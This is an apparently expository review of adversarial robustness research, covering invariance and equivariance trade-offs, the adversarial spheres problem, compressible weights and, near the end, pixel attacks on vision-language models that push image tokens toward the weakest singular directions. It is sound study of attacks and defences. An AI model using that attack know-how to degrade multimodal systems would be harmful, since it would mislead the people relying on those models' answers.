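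Training may still not find such a network. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, for certain datasets, gradient training of two-layer ReLU networks produces solutions that are easy to attack at the training points, even though robust solutions exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) obtains a similar result for data in nearly uncorrelated clusters, where the trained networks are accurate on new data but not robust. *Feature Averaging* (2024) allows bias terms and finds that the trained network's robust radius is smaller than the achievable one by a factor that grows as √k, where k is the number of clusters. In the dot problem, the loss of robustness grows in the same way with the number of positions.

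Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, suggest a mechanism that closely matches the dot example. Their two classes consist of K clusters with perpendicular centres. They argue that ReLU units learn the average direction of each class, which makes the network vulnerable to changes of length about 1/√K. Raising the activation to a higher power makes the units learn the individual centres instead, and the network then withstands changes of length up to about 0.707. If we take the white and black dots at every position as the centres, their formula gives the sum of the pixels for power 1 and the sum of the cubed pixels for power 3.

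The match isn't a proof, because Min and Vidal's theorem requires perpendicular centres, and a white dot and a black dot at the same position point in opposite directions. They prove how robust the two classifiers are, but they only conjecture that training finds them, based on a partial analysis and experiments. In their tests on real datasets, shallow networks with the modified activation were also much more robust than ordinary ReLU networks.

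## Do models trained for more invariance become easier to attack in practice?

Networks trained on a wider range of rotations and shifts usually become easier to attack with small pixel changes. Experiments on networks with a symmetry built into their architecture have given conflicting results. Most of these studies measure invariance by shifting or rotating test pictures and counting how often the predicted label stays the same. This is a looser criterion than a zero first-order response, since the logits may change a good deal before the label does. The attacks are sensitivity-based, with a limit on the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation.

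### Shift-invariant networks against fully connected ones

Singla and colleagues, who proved that a shift-invariant linear classifier can use only an image's average brightness, also tested trained networks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), they compared convolutional networks that are exactly invariant to circular shifts with fully connected networks, whose predicted label stayed the same after a random shift only 16% to 21% of the time. The two kinds were about equally accurate on clean images, but the fully connected networks kept more of their accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack, especially at large perturbation budgets.

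These two designs differ in more than invariance, so a second experiment on MNIST is more informative. It used networks with a single convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the whole picture. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Circular padding lets the same filters slide to more positions, and the network averages the results. The padding adds no weights, so all the networks have the same number of parameters. Label consistency under shifts was 18% without padding, 30% with 16 pixels of padding, 71% with 24 and 98% with 28, and the more consistent networks were less robust.

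Results on harder datasets show the same pattern, but the comparisons are less controlled. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, ResNets were much more accurate than fully connected networks on clean images but less accurate under strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, ResNets had a shift consistency above 75%, compared with 35% for AlexNet and 29% for a sparse fully connected network. AlexNet and the sparse network had lower clean accuracy, but their accuracy fell more slowly as attacks grew stronger. On ImageNet, AlexNet was again the least consistent convolutional network (78%, with the others above 85%) and the most robust. Two vision transformers with shift consistencies of 78% and 84% were more robust than two ResNets with 87% and 88%.

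I put much less weight on the ImageNet results than on the padding experiment, because the differences in consistency are small and the networks also differ in depth, pooling and normalisation. Singla and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, batch normalisation, and found that AlexNet was also much more robust than VGG networks that don't use it.

### A case where shift invariance helps

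Singla and colleagues also built artificial signals with 2,000 entries to find out why invariance might matter. In the first dataset, each class contained n random, mutually perpendicular vectors. The shifts of even one such vector span all 2,000 dimensions. The second dataset contained sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. Shifting a wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so the shifts add no new dimensions. The table shows the average ℓ2 length of a successful attack.

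| Signals and network | 50 per class | 100 per class | 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, shift-invariant | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, shift-invariant | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

Shift invariance made the network about three times easier to attack on random vectors, but two to three times harder to attack on waves. Every wave averages to zero, so the invariant network can't be using brightness to classify them, and its decision must be nonlinear.

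Singla and colleagues used a third dataset to separate the effect of dimension from that of margin. They gave all vectors in a class a shared component of size p, which guarantees a gap between the classes, and tested only fully connected networks. With p = 0, going from 50 to 200 vectors per class cut the attack length from 0.106 to 0.060. With p = 0.3, it fell only from 0.181 to 0.170. Extra dimensions therefore reduce robustness only slightly if the gap stays wide. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness by adding dimensions to the data in a way that narrows the linear margin.

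As in the dot problem, invariance alone doesn't force the boundary to be close to the data. If the random vectors have length 1, like those in the third dataset, and there are 50 per class, the closest shifts of vectors from opposite classes are typically about 1.33 apart. A rule that picks the class with the nearest shifted training vector would keep every training signal about 0.67 from the boundary, 20 times the distance in the trained network. On the waves, the same rule would reach 0.707. An invariant classifier could therefore be robust on both datasets, but training came much closer to this on the waves.

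### Training on wider rotations

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues extended their earlier work on rotation training in *Can we have it all?* (2021). They trained standard and rotation-equivariant networks on images rotated by random angles, widening the range from 0 to ±180 degrees, and did the same with shifts and with both together. As the range widened, the networks' predictions stayed the same on more of the transformed images, but PGD attacks changed more of their predictions on untransformed ones. The pattern held on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

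The supplement to *Can we have it all?* reports that on MNIST, accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 fell from around 65% without rotations to 20% with the full range. The average distance to the boundary, estimated with DeepFool, fell from about 5 to below 4. This distance doesn't depend on the attack budget, so it shows that the boundary moved closer, though by less than the drop in accuracy might suggest.

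Kamath and colleagues then reversed the experiment and trained networks on attacked pictures, using increasingly large attack budgets. The networks became more robust to attack but less invariant to rotations and shifts. Their results for VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 show how large each effect is. "Rotated" means rotated by up to 180 degrees in either direction, and the attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255 on upright pictures.

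| Training | Accuracy, upright | Accuracy, rotated | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, upright pictures | 92.89% | 33.99% | 0.05% |
| Ordinary, rotated pictures | 85.00% | 83.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, upright pictures | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% |
| Adversarial, rotated pictures | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |

The attack breaks both ordinarily trained networks, so any trade-off between them is visible only at smaller attack budgets. In the third row, adversarial training lowers accuracy on rotated pictures by less than one point, so the reverse effect is weak by this measure. The conflict is clearest in the last row, where the network has to handle rotations and attacks together.

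Much of that conflict is a general loss of accuracy. The last network is still almost perfectly consistent under rotation (53.69% against 54.60%), but it classifies far fewer pictures correctly. About 60% of the upright pictures it gets right are still classified correctly under attack, compared with 56% for the adversarially trained network that never saw rotations. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, adding rotations lowered this share from 59% to 48%. Rotation training therefore lowers robust accuracy in both cases, but it makes correctly classified pictures easier to attack only with TRADES.

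The attack looks strong enough, because increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered the two adversarially trained networks' accuracy by less than two points.

### What does the cyclic-code theorem prove?

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a simple statistical model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 entries. The first, x₀, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each other entry xₜ is normally distributed with mean 2cₜy/√d and variance 1, where cₜ is +1 or −1. Each of these d entries alone contains almost no information about the label, but together they predict it with about 97% accuracy.

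The signs cₜ come from a cyclic code, here a set of strings that are all shifts of one another, with any two differing in at least a fixed fraction of places. A "rotation" shifts the d weak entries by a multiple of m places and leaves x₀ alone, much as a quarter turn of an image leaves the centre pixel in place. Spatial accuracy is accuracy after a random rotation, and adversarial accuracy is accuracy when an attacker may change each entry by up to 4/√d.

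For any classifier and any η > 0, the theorem states two limits:

- If adversarial accuracy is at least 1 − η, spatial accuracy is at most ηp/(1 − p).
- If spatial accuracy is at least 1 − η, adversarial accuracy is at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p.

With p = 0.95, an adversarial accuracy of 99% would cap spatial accuracy at 19%, but a spatial accuracy of 95% caps adversarial accuracy only at 95%.

The 19% figure applies to a classifier that can't exist. An attacker can subtract 2cₜy/√d from each weak entry, which uses half the budget and turns those entries into pure noise. Only x₀ then contains information about the label, so no classifier can have an adversarial accuracy above p. At p = 0.95, the first limit therefore matters only for adversarial accuracies between 94.7% and 95%, where it caps spatial accuracy at a value between 95% and 100%.

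A classifier that uses only x₀ has 95% spatial accuracy and 95% adversarial accuracy, because rotations don't move x₀ and, if d is above 16, the attacker can't change its sign. So the two kinds of accuracy hardly conflict at this value of p. But they conflict when x₀ is nearly useless. At p = 0.5, a classifier with 90% spatial accuracy has at most 10% adversarial accuracy, because it must rely on the weak entries, and the attacker can reverse all of them.

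The proof in *Can we have it all?* hardly depends on symmetry. It applies an earlier theorem on accuracy and robustness separately to each rotated version of the data. This step requires that the attacker can replace any pattern of signs with any other, which a budget of 4/√d allows. Arbitrary rearrangements of the entries, with no group structure, would give the same limits.

The attacker can reproduce the effect of every rotation by changing the means of the weak entries. A classifier's spatial accuracy in this model is therefore never lower than its adversarial accuracy. The cyclic code ensures that the best classifier for unrotated data, which is at least 97% accurate, falls to 85% or less on rotated data, so spatial accuracy differs from ordinary accuracy.

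The supplement also proves a tighter version, in which spatial accuracy approaches 1 − m/d as p tends to ½ and η tends to 0. No classifier can approach that limit either, since adversarial accuracy can't exceed p.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that robustness to pixel noise and robustness to small rotations and shifts are nearly mutually exclusive in a different data model. The inputs again have one strong feature, which noise can't destroy, and many weak ones. But the features now form a grid, and unlike in the cyclic-code model, a small rotation or shift can move the strong feature, to any of N positions (49 for shifts of up to three pixels). A classifier can withstand these moves by ignoring all N positions, but it then depends on weak features that pixel noise can overwhelm. If it uses the strong feature instead, it can withstand the noise,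 but an attacker can hide that feature among the others by moving it.

In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who combines both kinds of perturbation. In their statistical model, no linear classifier does better than trivial accuracy against this attacker.

### Equivariant networks that resist attacks

Wang and colleagues report the opposite effect for built-in symmetry. Their most robust design on ordinary CIFAR pictures sends the picture through three parallel branches in the first layer: a standard one, one equivariant to quarter turns and one equivariant to changes of scale. On CIFAR-100, with no adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was as follows:

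| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.49% | below 1% |
| With scale branch | 21.34% | 1.38% |
| With rotation branch | 24.72% | 3.81% |
| With both | 29.62% | 6.04% |

They also built a ten-layer network in which every convolutional layer is rotation-equivariant. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD attack was 64.96% at ε = 0.01, 52.37% at 0.03 and 37.80% at 0.05. A standard network with adversarial training reached 67.0%, 54.0% and 42.1% at the same ε values.

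If these figures are right, an architectural change alone gives almost the full benefit of adversarial training. That would be remarkable, because the ordinarily trained VGG-16 in the previous experiments kept almost no accuracy at a budget of 8/255, just above the 0.03 used here, with or without rotation training.

The main reason to doubt these results is the choice of attacks. Wang and colleagues used only PGD and a single-step gradient attack, and they don't state how many steps PGD took. Both attacks fail if the network masks its gradients, and the evaluation didn't include a gradient-free attack or one adapted to the architecture. The results don't show the most obvious signs of masking, since PGD reduces accuracy more than the single-step attack does and accuracy falls to 12.46% at ε = 0.10. But a stronger attack could still lower the reported accuracies considerably.

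Results on CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of corruption such as blur and noise, add to the doubt. At ε = 0.01, accuracy under attack averaged 7.28% for the standard network, 13.59% for the network with a rotation branch, and only 2.95% for the network with both branches, which was the most robust on clean pictures. Its robustness may not be a general property of the network, since it disappears when pictures are slightly blurred or noisy.

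The networks also differ in size, because adding parallel branches widens the first layer. Wang and colleagues give no parameter counts, so some of the gain could come from extra features. Equivariance is also not enough by itself. Two other equivariant versions were much weaker, one that combined the same three branches with learned weights and one that applied the equivariant layers in sequence. Both did worse than the standard network on CIFAR-10C.

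The theory doesn't settle this question. According to one theorem, the gradient changes much more for steps perpendicular to the orbit than for steps along it, with no bound on how much. The squared distance from the origin, |x|², is a counterexample. It is invariant to every rotation, and its gradient is 2x, so a step of length t changes the gradient by 2t whether the step is along the orbit or perpendicular to it.

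The proof assumes that the gradient stays about the same along the orbit because its length does, but the gradient rotates with the picture. For perpendicular steps, the proof shows only that symmetry doesn't limit the change, so the change could still be small. Even if the theorem were true, it would leave the perpendicular directions unprotected, and those include nearly all the directions available to a pixel attack.

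### Attacks that rotate or shift the picture

Built-in symmetry helps more clearly when the attacker can only rotate or shift the picture. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that an attacker who picks the worst rotation and shift can fool the best networks of the time, and that training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures gives relatively little protection. Gradient methods don't reliably find the worst combination of rotation and shift.

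An exactly invariant network can't be fooled by the movements it is invariant to. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) built such a network for shifts, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel, and certified its accuracy under shift attacks. Its standard accuracy was 1.08% lower. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) found that the symmetry has to hold when the network is in use. Positional encodings, which mark where each part of the picture is, help the network train but break the symmetry. Keeping them after training can reduce robustness to adversarial shifts, and removing them restores it.

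None of this protects against a pixel attack, so the same network can be immune to shifts and fragile to noise.

### What could reconcile the results?

One difference is how the network gets its symmetry. Kamath and colleagues widened the range of training rotations, while Wang and colleagues changed the layers, and the two approaches are not equivalent for a real network. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, compared the two approaches on nine datasets, using quarter turns and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. When trained from scratch, an equivariant version was 10.26 points more accurate than the standard network, with a sixth of the parameters. An invariant version, which discards the orientation at the end, was 4.97 points less accurate than the equivariant one but still more accurate than the standard network. Training the standard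 network on rotated pictures lowered its accuracy by 7.71 points.

The study didn't include attacks, so it doesn't show which version is most robust. It does show that training on rotations and building in the same invariance can move accuracy in opposite directions. Comparisons also need to check model size, because two networks with equally wide representations had 8.44 million and 50.32 million parameters. The equivariant network lost its advantage after pre-training on ImageNet and fell 2.84 points behind, so results from small networks trained from scratch may not carry over.

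Equivariant layers alone don't prevent the trade-off. Kamath and colleagues' rotation-equivariant networks also became less robust as the range of training rotations grew. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding if equivariant layers help at first and rotation training then removes some of the benefit.

It also matters whether the transformation preserves an image's class. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a network trained on MNIST digits at every angle has to give different labels to nearly identical pictures. No classifier can keep both pictures far from its decision boundary. This probably explains part of the fall from 65% to 20% on MNIST. It doesn't explain the fall on CIFAR-10, where rotating an object doesn't make it look like a different class.

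Capacity and training difficulty are a better explanation there. VGG-16's accuracy on upright images fell by 8 points when it had to learn every rotation, and by 25 points when it had to do so under adversarial training. ResNet-18's fell by 18 points under adversarial training. A purely geometric conflict should not depend so much on the architecture. But capacity can't explain the padding experiment, where the networks had the same number of weights and similar tasks.

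The last difference is which features the symmetry leaves available. In *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*, Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026) studied a simulated quantum classifier that reads a picture along concentric rings, so that a rotation shifts the values around each ring. Rotation doesn't change a ring's average brightness, so a pattern that is uniform on each ring is a fixed direction. On several datasets the classifier relied heavily on these averages, and attacks that changed them were effective.

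Removing the ring averages from the classifier's final measurement made it more robust to attacks designed on four other models, and reduced accuracy on clean pictures less than adversarial training did. The classifier was equally rotation-invariant before and after. Its vulnerability came from the particular invariant feature it used, as with the shift-invariant classifiers that rely on overall brightness. An attacker with direct access to the classifier might do better than these attacks did.

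### Training for both kinds of robustness

Kamath and colleagues found that training a network for rotation invariance and adversarial robustness one after the other fails to produce both. When they retrained an adversarially robust VGG-16 on rotated images, its accuracy on such images rose to 83.99%, but its accuracy under attack fell to zero. When they reversed the order, the network lost its rotation invariance.

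Their alternative, CuSP, uses a curriculum that starts with easier examples. It rotates each training picture at random and then attacks it. Whenever the learning rate drops, the range of rotations and the attack budget increase, for example from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees and from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. The table compares CuSP with adversarial training at full difficulty from the start.

| Network and training | Upright | Rotated | Under attack |
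|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, full difficulty | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |
| VGG-16, curriculum | 64.96% | 61.41% | 36.01% |
| VGG-16, rotation training, then curriculum | 66.58% | 63.04% | 37.16% |
| ResNet-18, full difficulty | 65.30% | 64.53% | 38.00% |
| ResNet-18, curriculum | 71.31% | 68.67% | 38.84% |
| ResNet-18, rotation training, then curriculum | 72.27% | 70.15% | 38.48% |

VGG-16 improves on all three measures at once, so part of the apparent trade-off came from how the network was trained. ResNet-18 gains less than one point under attack. With TRADES, the same curriculum gains half a point, or nothing if rotation training comes first. No curriculum network matches the specialists, which with VGG-16 reach about 84% on rotated pictures or 45% under attack.

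Both parts of the curriculum contribute. When training raised only the attack budget gradually and used full rotations throughout, VGG-16 scored 61.07% on rotated pictures but only 33.63% under attack. When training widened only the rotations gradually and used the full attack budget throughout, it scored 55.54% on rotated pictures and 35.57% under attack.

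## Does suppressing some directions make a network easier to attack?

Suppressing directions makes a network easier to attack if those directions contain evidence about the class, because the network then bases its decision on fewer directions and an attacker has less evidence to cancel. Here, a direction is suppressed if a classifier gives that input coordinate no weight, or if a layer inside a network shrinks it almost to nothing, as happens with the weakest singular vectors of the layer's weight matrix. This section covers only sensitivity-based attacks.

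### Evidence spread over many coordinates

Suppose an input has d coordinates, each equal to μy plus independent random noise with variance 1, where the label y is +1 or −1. Every coordinate is then equally informative about y. A linear classifier adds up k of the coordinates and predicts the sign of the total.

For a noise-free input with label +1, the total is kμ. The gradient of the total has k entries equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its length is √k. The boundary distance is therefore

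kμ/√k = μ√k.

A classifier that uses all d coordinates has a boundary distance of μ√d. Ignoring three quarters of the coordinates halves this distance, and ignoring 99% of them divides it by ten.

Test accuracy may not reveal the difference. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of √k, so the error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −μ√k. With d = 400 and μ = 0.5, the full classifier has a boundary distance of 10 and an error rate of about 10⁻²³. A classifier that uses only 100 coordinates has a boundary distance of 5 and an error rate of about 3 in 10 million. A test set of 10,000 inputs would almost certainly show no errors for either classifier.

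The same calculation shows how ignoring some directions makes a classifier more sensitive to others. To produce a total of M from k coordinates, each weight must be M/(kμ), which gives the gradient a length of M/(μ√k). A classifier that reaches the same total with a quarter of the coordinates is therefore twice as sensitive to a step along its gradient.

Ignoring coordinates that contain no evidence does no harm and can make a classifier harder to attack. If only 100 of the 400 coordinates contain evidence, a classifier that adds up all 400 has a total of 50 and a gradient of length 20, so its boundary distance is 2.5. Dropping the other 300 coordinates shortens the gradient to 10 and raises the distance to 5.

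The effect also depends on which norm measures the attack's size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show that a small attack can raise the loss by about its size times the "dual" norm of the gradient. The dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries (the ℓ1 norm) when the attack is measured in ℓ∞, and the largest absolute entry when it is measured in ℓ1. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the dual norm of its weights.

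| Attack budget | Dual norm of the gradient | Boundary distance | Effect of ignoring three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | k | μ | None |
| ℓ2 | √k | μ√k | Halves it |
| ℓ1 | 1 | μk | Divides it by four |

An ℓ∞ attacker can change each coordinate independently up to a fixed limit, so dropping a coordinate removes some of the evidence and an equal share of the attacker's influence. Concentration therefore matters for ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks in this model, but not for ℓ∞ attacks.

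### Points on two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) study a problem in which every direction is equally informative, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (which first appeared as *Adversarial Spheres*). Each input is a random point on one of two spheres centered on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to identify the sphere, which depends only on the input's length.

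A classifier that compares a point's full length with 1.15 is always right, and every outer point is 0.15 from its boundary. Suppose the classifier uses only 40% of the coordinates. In high dimensions, these contain about 40% of almost every point's squared length. The used part of a typical outer point therefore has length √0.4 × 1.3 = 0.822, and the matching threshold is √0.4 × 1.15 = 0.727, so the boundary is only 0.095 away. As in the linear example, the distance is multiplied by the square root of the fraction used.

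The partial classifier also makes errors on the spheres themselves, which the full classifier never does. An attacker can make it misclassify a typical outer point with a step of about 0.118, by shrinking the coordinates it uses and enlarging the ones it ignores. Enlarging the ignored coordinates doesn't change the output, but it keeps the point on the outer sphere, so the true label stays the same.

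These errors are far too rare for a test set to detect. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that, with 2,000 dimensions, such a classifier can ignore 62% of the input and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. Their formula gives about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ if the threshold makes errors equally likely on both spheres, so 10⁻¹⁴ may be the rate for the inner sphere alone.

The 62% figure was calculated, but the researchers also trained a network that was too small for the problem. It had 1,000 hidden units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the 2,000 inputs. These sums can depend on at most 1,000 independent directions, so the network ignored at least half of the input space. Its estimated error rates were 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

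Networks of this type are useful because their boundary has an exact formula. After a rotation of the axes, it is the set of points where

Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1.

The network classifies every point correctly if every αᵢ is between 1/1.3² (about 0.592) and 1. If αᵢ is smaller, the network is too insensitive to direction i and makes errors on the outer sphere, and if αᵢ is larger, it is too sensitive and makes errors on the inner sphere. But accuracy on typical points depends mainly on the average of the αᵢ, so low values in some directions can offset high values in others. Both classifiers in the example above have an average αᵢ of 0.756, although the full one has 0.756 in every direction and the partial one has 1.89 in the directions it uses and 0 in the rest.

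Training did not reliably keep the coefficients in the right range. With 500 dimensions and a million training examples, 325 of the 500 coefficients ended up outside it, although the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the same design reached a perfect solution. When the researchers started another training run from a perfect solution, the average loss kept falling, but they could find adversarial examples after 1,000 steps.

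An ordinary ReLU network showed a similar gap between accuracy and robustness. It made no errors on 20 million random points in 500 dimensions, yet an attack confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every classifier, whichever directions it uses. If a classifier is correct on a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and n is the number of dimensions. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. Three different network designs came close to the limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure. At a given error rate, then, using different directions could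 hardly have made them more robust, and ignoring directions reduces robustness on the spheres by causing errors.

The limit applies less well to images. For MNIST, the researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies an average distance of 6.59 from them. A convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had an average distance of only 1.3, so its error rate doesn't explain its vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make the related objection that image data do not spread evenly over all input dimensions, because neighbouring pixels are correlated.

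Classifiers of spheres can also fail in the opposite way. Jacobsen and colleagues found that they could move inner points to the outer sphere without changing an invertible network's prediction.

### Networks with a few strong directions

Engineers compress networks to save memory and computing time, which is easier when a few parts of each weight matrix dominate. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* examines two kinds of matrix with this structure. In a nearly low-rank matrix, a few singular values are much larger than the rest. In a row-sparse matrix, a few rows contain most of the total magnitude, so engineers can remove the neurons for the other rows.

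Low rank makes the remaining directions stronger if the overall size of the weights stays the same. The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Take a matrix with 400 singular values and a Frobenius norm of 20:

| Nonzero singular values, all equal | Size of each |
|---|---|
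| 400 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 |

Suppressing three quarters of the directions doubles the amplification along the rest, by the same square-root rule as before.

The study proves bounds for matrices whose singular values are unequal. Let F be the Frobenius norm, h the number of singular values and k the number that count as dominant. Let ε be the share of the sum of singular values that lies outside the dominant ones, and let β measure their spread, so that the kth largest is (1 − β) times the largest. The largest singular value is then at most

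((1 − ε)/(1 − β)) × (√h/k) × F

and at least

√((1 − hε²)/k) × F.

When ε is small, the lower bound shows that low rank increases sensitivity. The upper bound alone would not show this, since the true value could be well below it. For the matrix with 100 equal singular values, the upper bound is 4 and the lower bound is 2, which is also the true value.

One layer of a network may discard what another amplifies. Suppose two successive layers each have one large singular value and the rest are almost zero. If the first layer's strong output direction is perpendicular to the second layer's strong input direction, a perturbation that the first layer amplifies nearly disappears in the second. The study therefore multiplies the layers' bounds together, with correction factors for how well their strong directions line up. For two-class problems, it proves that the loss under attack is at most the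 ordinary loss plus the product of the attack budget, this combined bound, and the size of the final layer's weights.

The researchers tested this bound on small networks that separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They varied the rank of the layers and compared the bound with the measured gap between the loss under attack and the ordinary loss. The bound and the gap had a correlation of 0.947, but the bound was about ten times larger. The bound is therefore a good guide to which of these networks is more vulnerable, but a poor estimate of how vulnerable each one is.

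The bound also doesn't account for how far apart the classes are after the network transforms them. A strong direction amplifies differences between classes as well as attacks. A linear classifier for two classes can be the most robust one possible even though it depends on a single direction, however many inputs it has. Low rank is harmful if it discards useful evidence or amplifies attacks more than differences between classes.

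### What happens when researchers make networks more compressible?

The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They penalised the sum of the first layer's singular values, which favours low rank, and rescaled the layer after every step to keep its Frobenius norm constant. As the penalty increased, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks aligned more closely with the layer's top singular vectors and produced larger changes in the hidden representation relative to its original size.

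The earlier finding that attacks on a compressible network concentrate on a few strong directions came from a similar experiment with 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. For one picture, the researchers also tracked an attack that uses only the network's outputs. It settled on the same kind of direction but took many more steps.

The clearest figures come from two pretrained image transformers. The researchers trained them further with a penalty that makes a few neurons dominate, and attacked them with a small ℓ∞ budget (2/255 for models of this kind).

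| Penalty strength | ViT on CIFAR-10, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin on SVHN, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin Transformer results are the more convincing of the two. The model's clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points while its accuracy under attack fell by 30.1 points, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the larger drop. The pattern also appeared in convolutional networks, including under an attack that doesn't use gradients, which makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but did not remove the effect.

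Strong directions in the weights are the same for every input, so they should also make universal perturbations more effective. The researchers tested this by comparing two ways of making a network more sensitive. Enlarging all the weights made the network more vulnerable to attacks designed for individual pictures but not to universal ones, while making it more compressible increased its vulnerability to both. Training against universal perturbations had the reverse effect on the weights, making the dominant rows more equal in size.

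Not every kind of sparsity is harmful. With a standard version of the penalty on rows, robustness rose slightly at very low strengths before it fell. The rise probably occurred because this version also shrinks the weights overall. Penalising individual weights, so that each neuron uses fewer inputs, offset the harm from dominant neurons under ℓ∞ attacks. This fits the dual-norm rule, because the ℓ1 norm of a neuron's row determines how far an ℓ∞ attack can change the neuron's value, and for a fixed ℓ2 length, that norm is smaller when the weight is concentrated in fewer entries. The same penalty did not offset the harm from low rank under ℓ2 attacks. Earlier research on sparsity and robustness is also divided, with several papers reporting benefits.

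These experiments cannot separate the effect of weakening some directions from that of strengthening others, because keeping the Frobenius norm constant makes both happen together. Setting only a trained layer's smallest singular values to zero would not change its largest singular value, which is the most the layer can amplify an attack. The network could still become easier to attack if the deleted directions had helped to separate the classes. I think the strengthening more likely caused most of the damage in these networks, because attacks moved toward the strong directions and a separate experiment improved robustness under pruning partly by making the dominant neurons more equal.

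### Weak directions inside vision-language models

In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) find that attacks push a model's hidden representations toward the weakest directions of its layers. The models they study take a picture and a question as input and answer in text. Such a model turns the picture into a list of vectors called tokens, which pass through many layers. Each linear layer multiplies each token by a weight matrix. If a token lies along the matrix's weakest singular directions, the output is close to zero, and later layers receive little of the token's information.

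The researchers measured the share of each token's squared length that lies along a chosen set of singular directions. They then searched for small changes to the image that increase this share for the weakest directions of selected layers. They tested Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, with about 7 billion parameters each, and Gemma 3, with 4 billion. Each setting used 100 ImageNet photographs, and no pixel value changed by more than 0.005.

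They measured the damage by comparing the model's answer to the attacked picture with its answer to the original. BERTScore measures how similar the two answers are in meaning, and ROUGE-L measures how much wording they share in the same order. A lower score means a more damaging attack. The table shows how much further the new attack reduced each model's BERTScore than the strongest of six existing attacks did.

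| Model | Further relative reduction in BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.9% to 19.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Up to 7.46% |
| Gemma 3 | Up to 0.80% |

BERTScore changes little even when an answer changes a lot, so small percentage differences can reflect real differences between answers. At the largest budget, for example, Gemma 3's attacked answers had an average BERTScore of 0.849 but a ROUGE-L score of only 0.221. Even so, the Gemma 3 advantage is weak evidence. It is at most about 0.007, while individual answers vary by 0.03 to 0.04, and an existing attack scored slightly better at the largest budget.

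For LLaVA-1.5, a few complete failures may account for most of the attack's advantage. At one budget, the average score was 0.819 with a standard deviation of 0.213. That is roughly what would result if 6 of the 100 answers scored zero and the rest scored about 0.87, close to the averages for the best existing attacks. The effect on Qwen2.5-VL was much broader. At the largest budget, its ROUGE-L score fell to 0.010, compared with 0.199 for the best existing attack, so almost none of the original wording survived.

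The researchers also checked whether attacks move toward weak directions when their objective doesn't reward it. Using an existing attack that makes hidden representations as different as possible from the originals, they measured the share of squared length along the ten strongest and ten weakest directions of selected layers. In two kinds of layer in the models' feed-forward blocks, the share along the weakest directions rose, while the share along the strongest stayed the same or fell. Attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, did not show this pattern.

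### How can strong and weak directions both matter?

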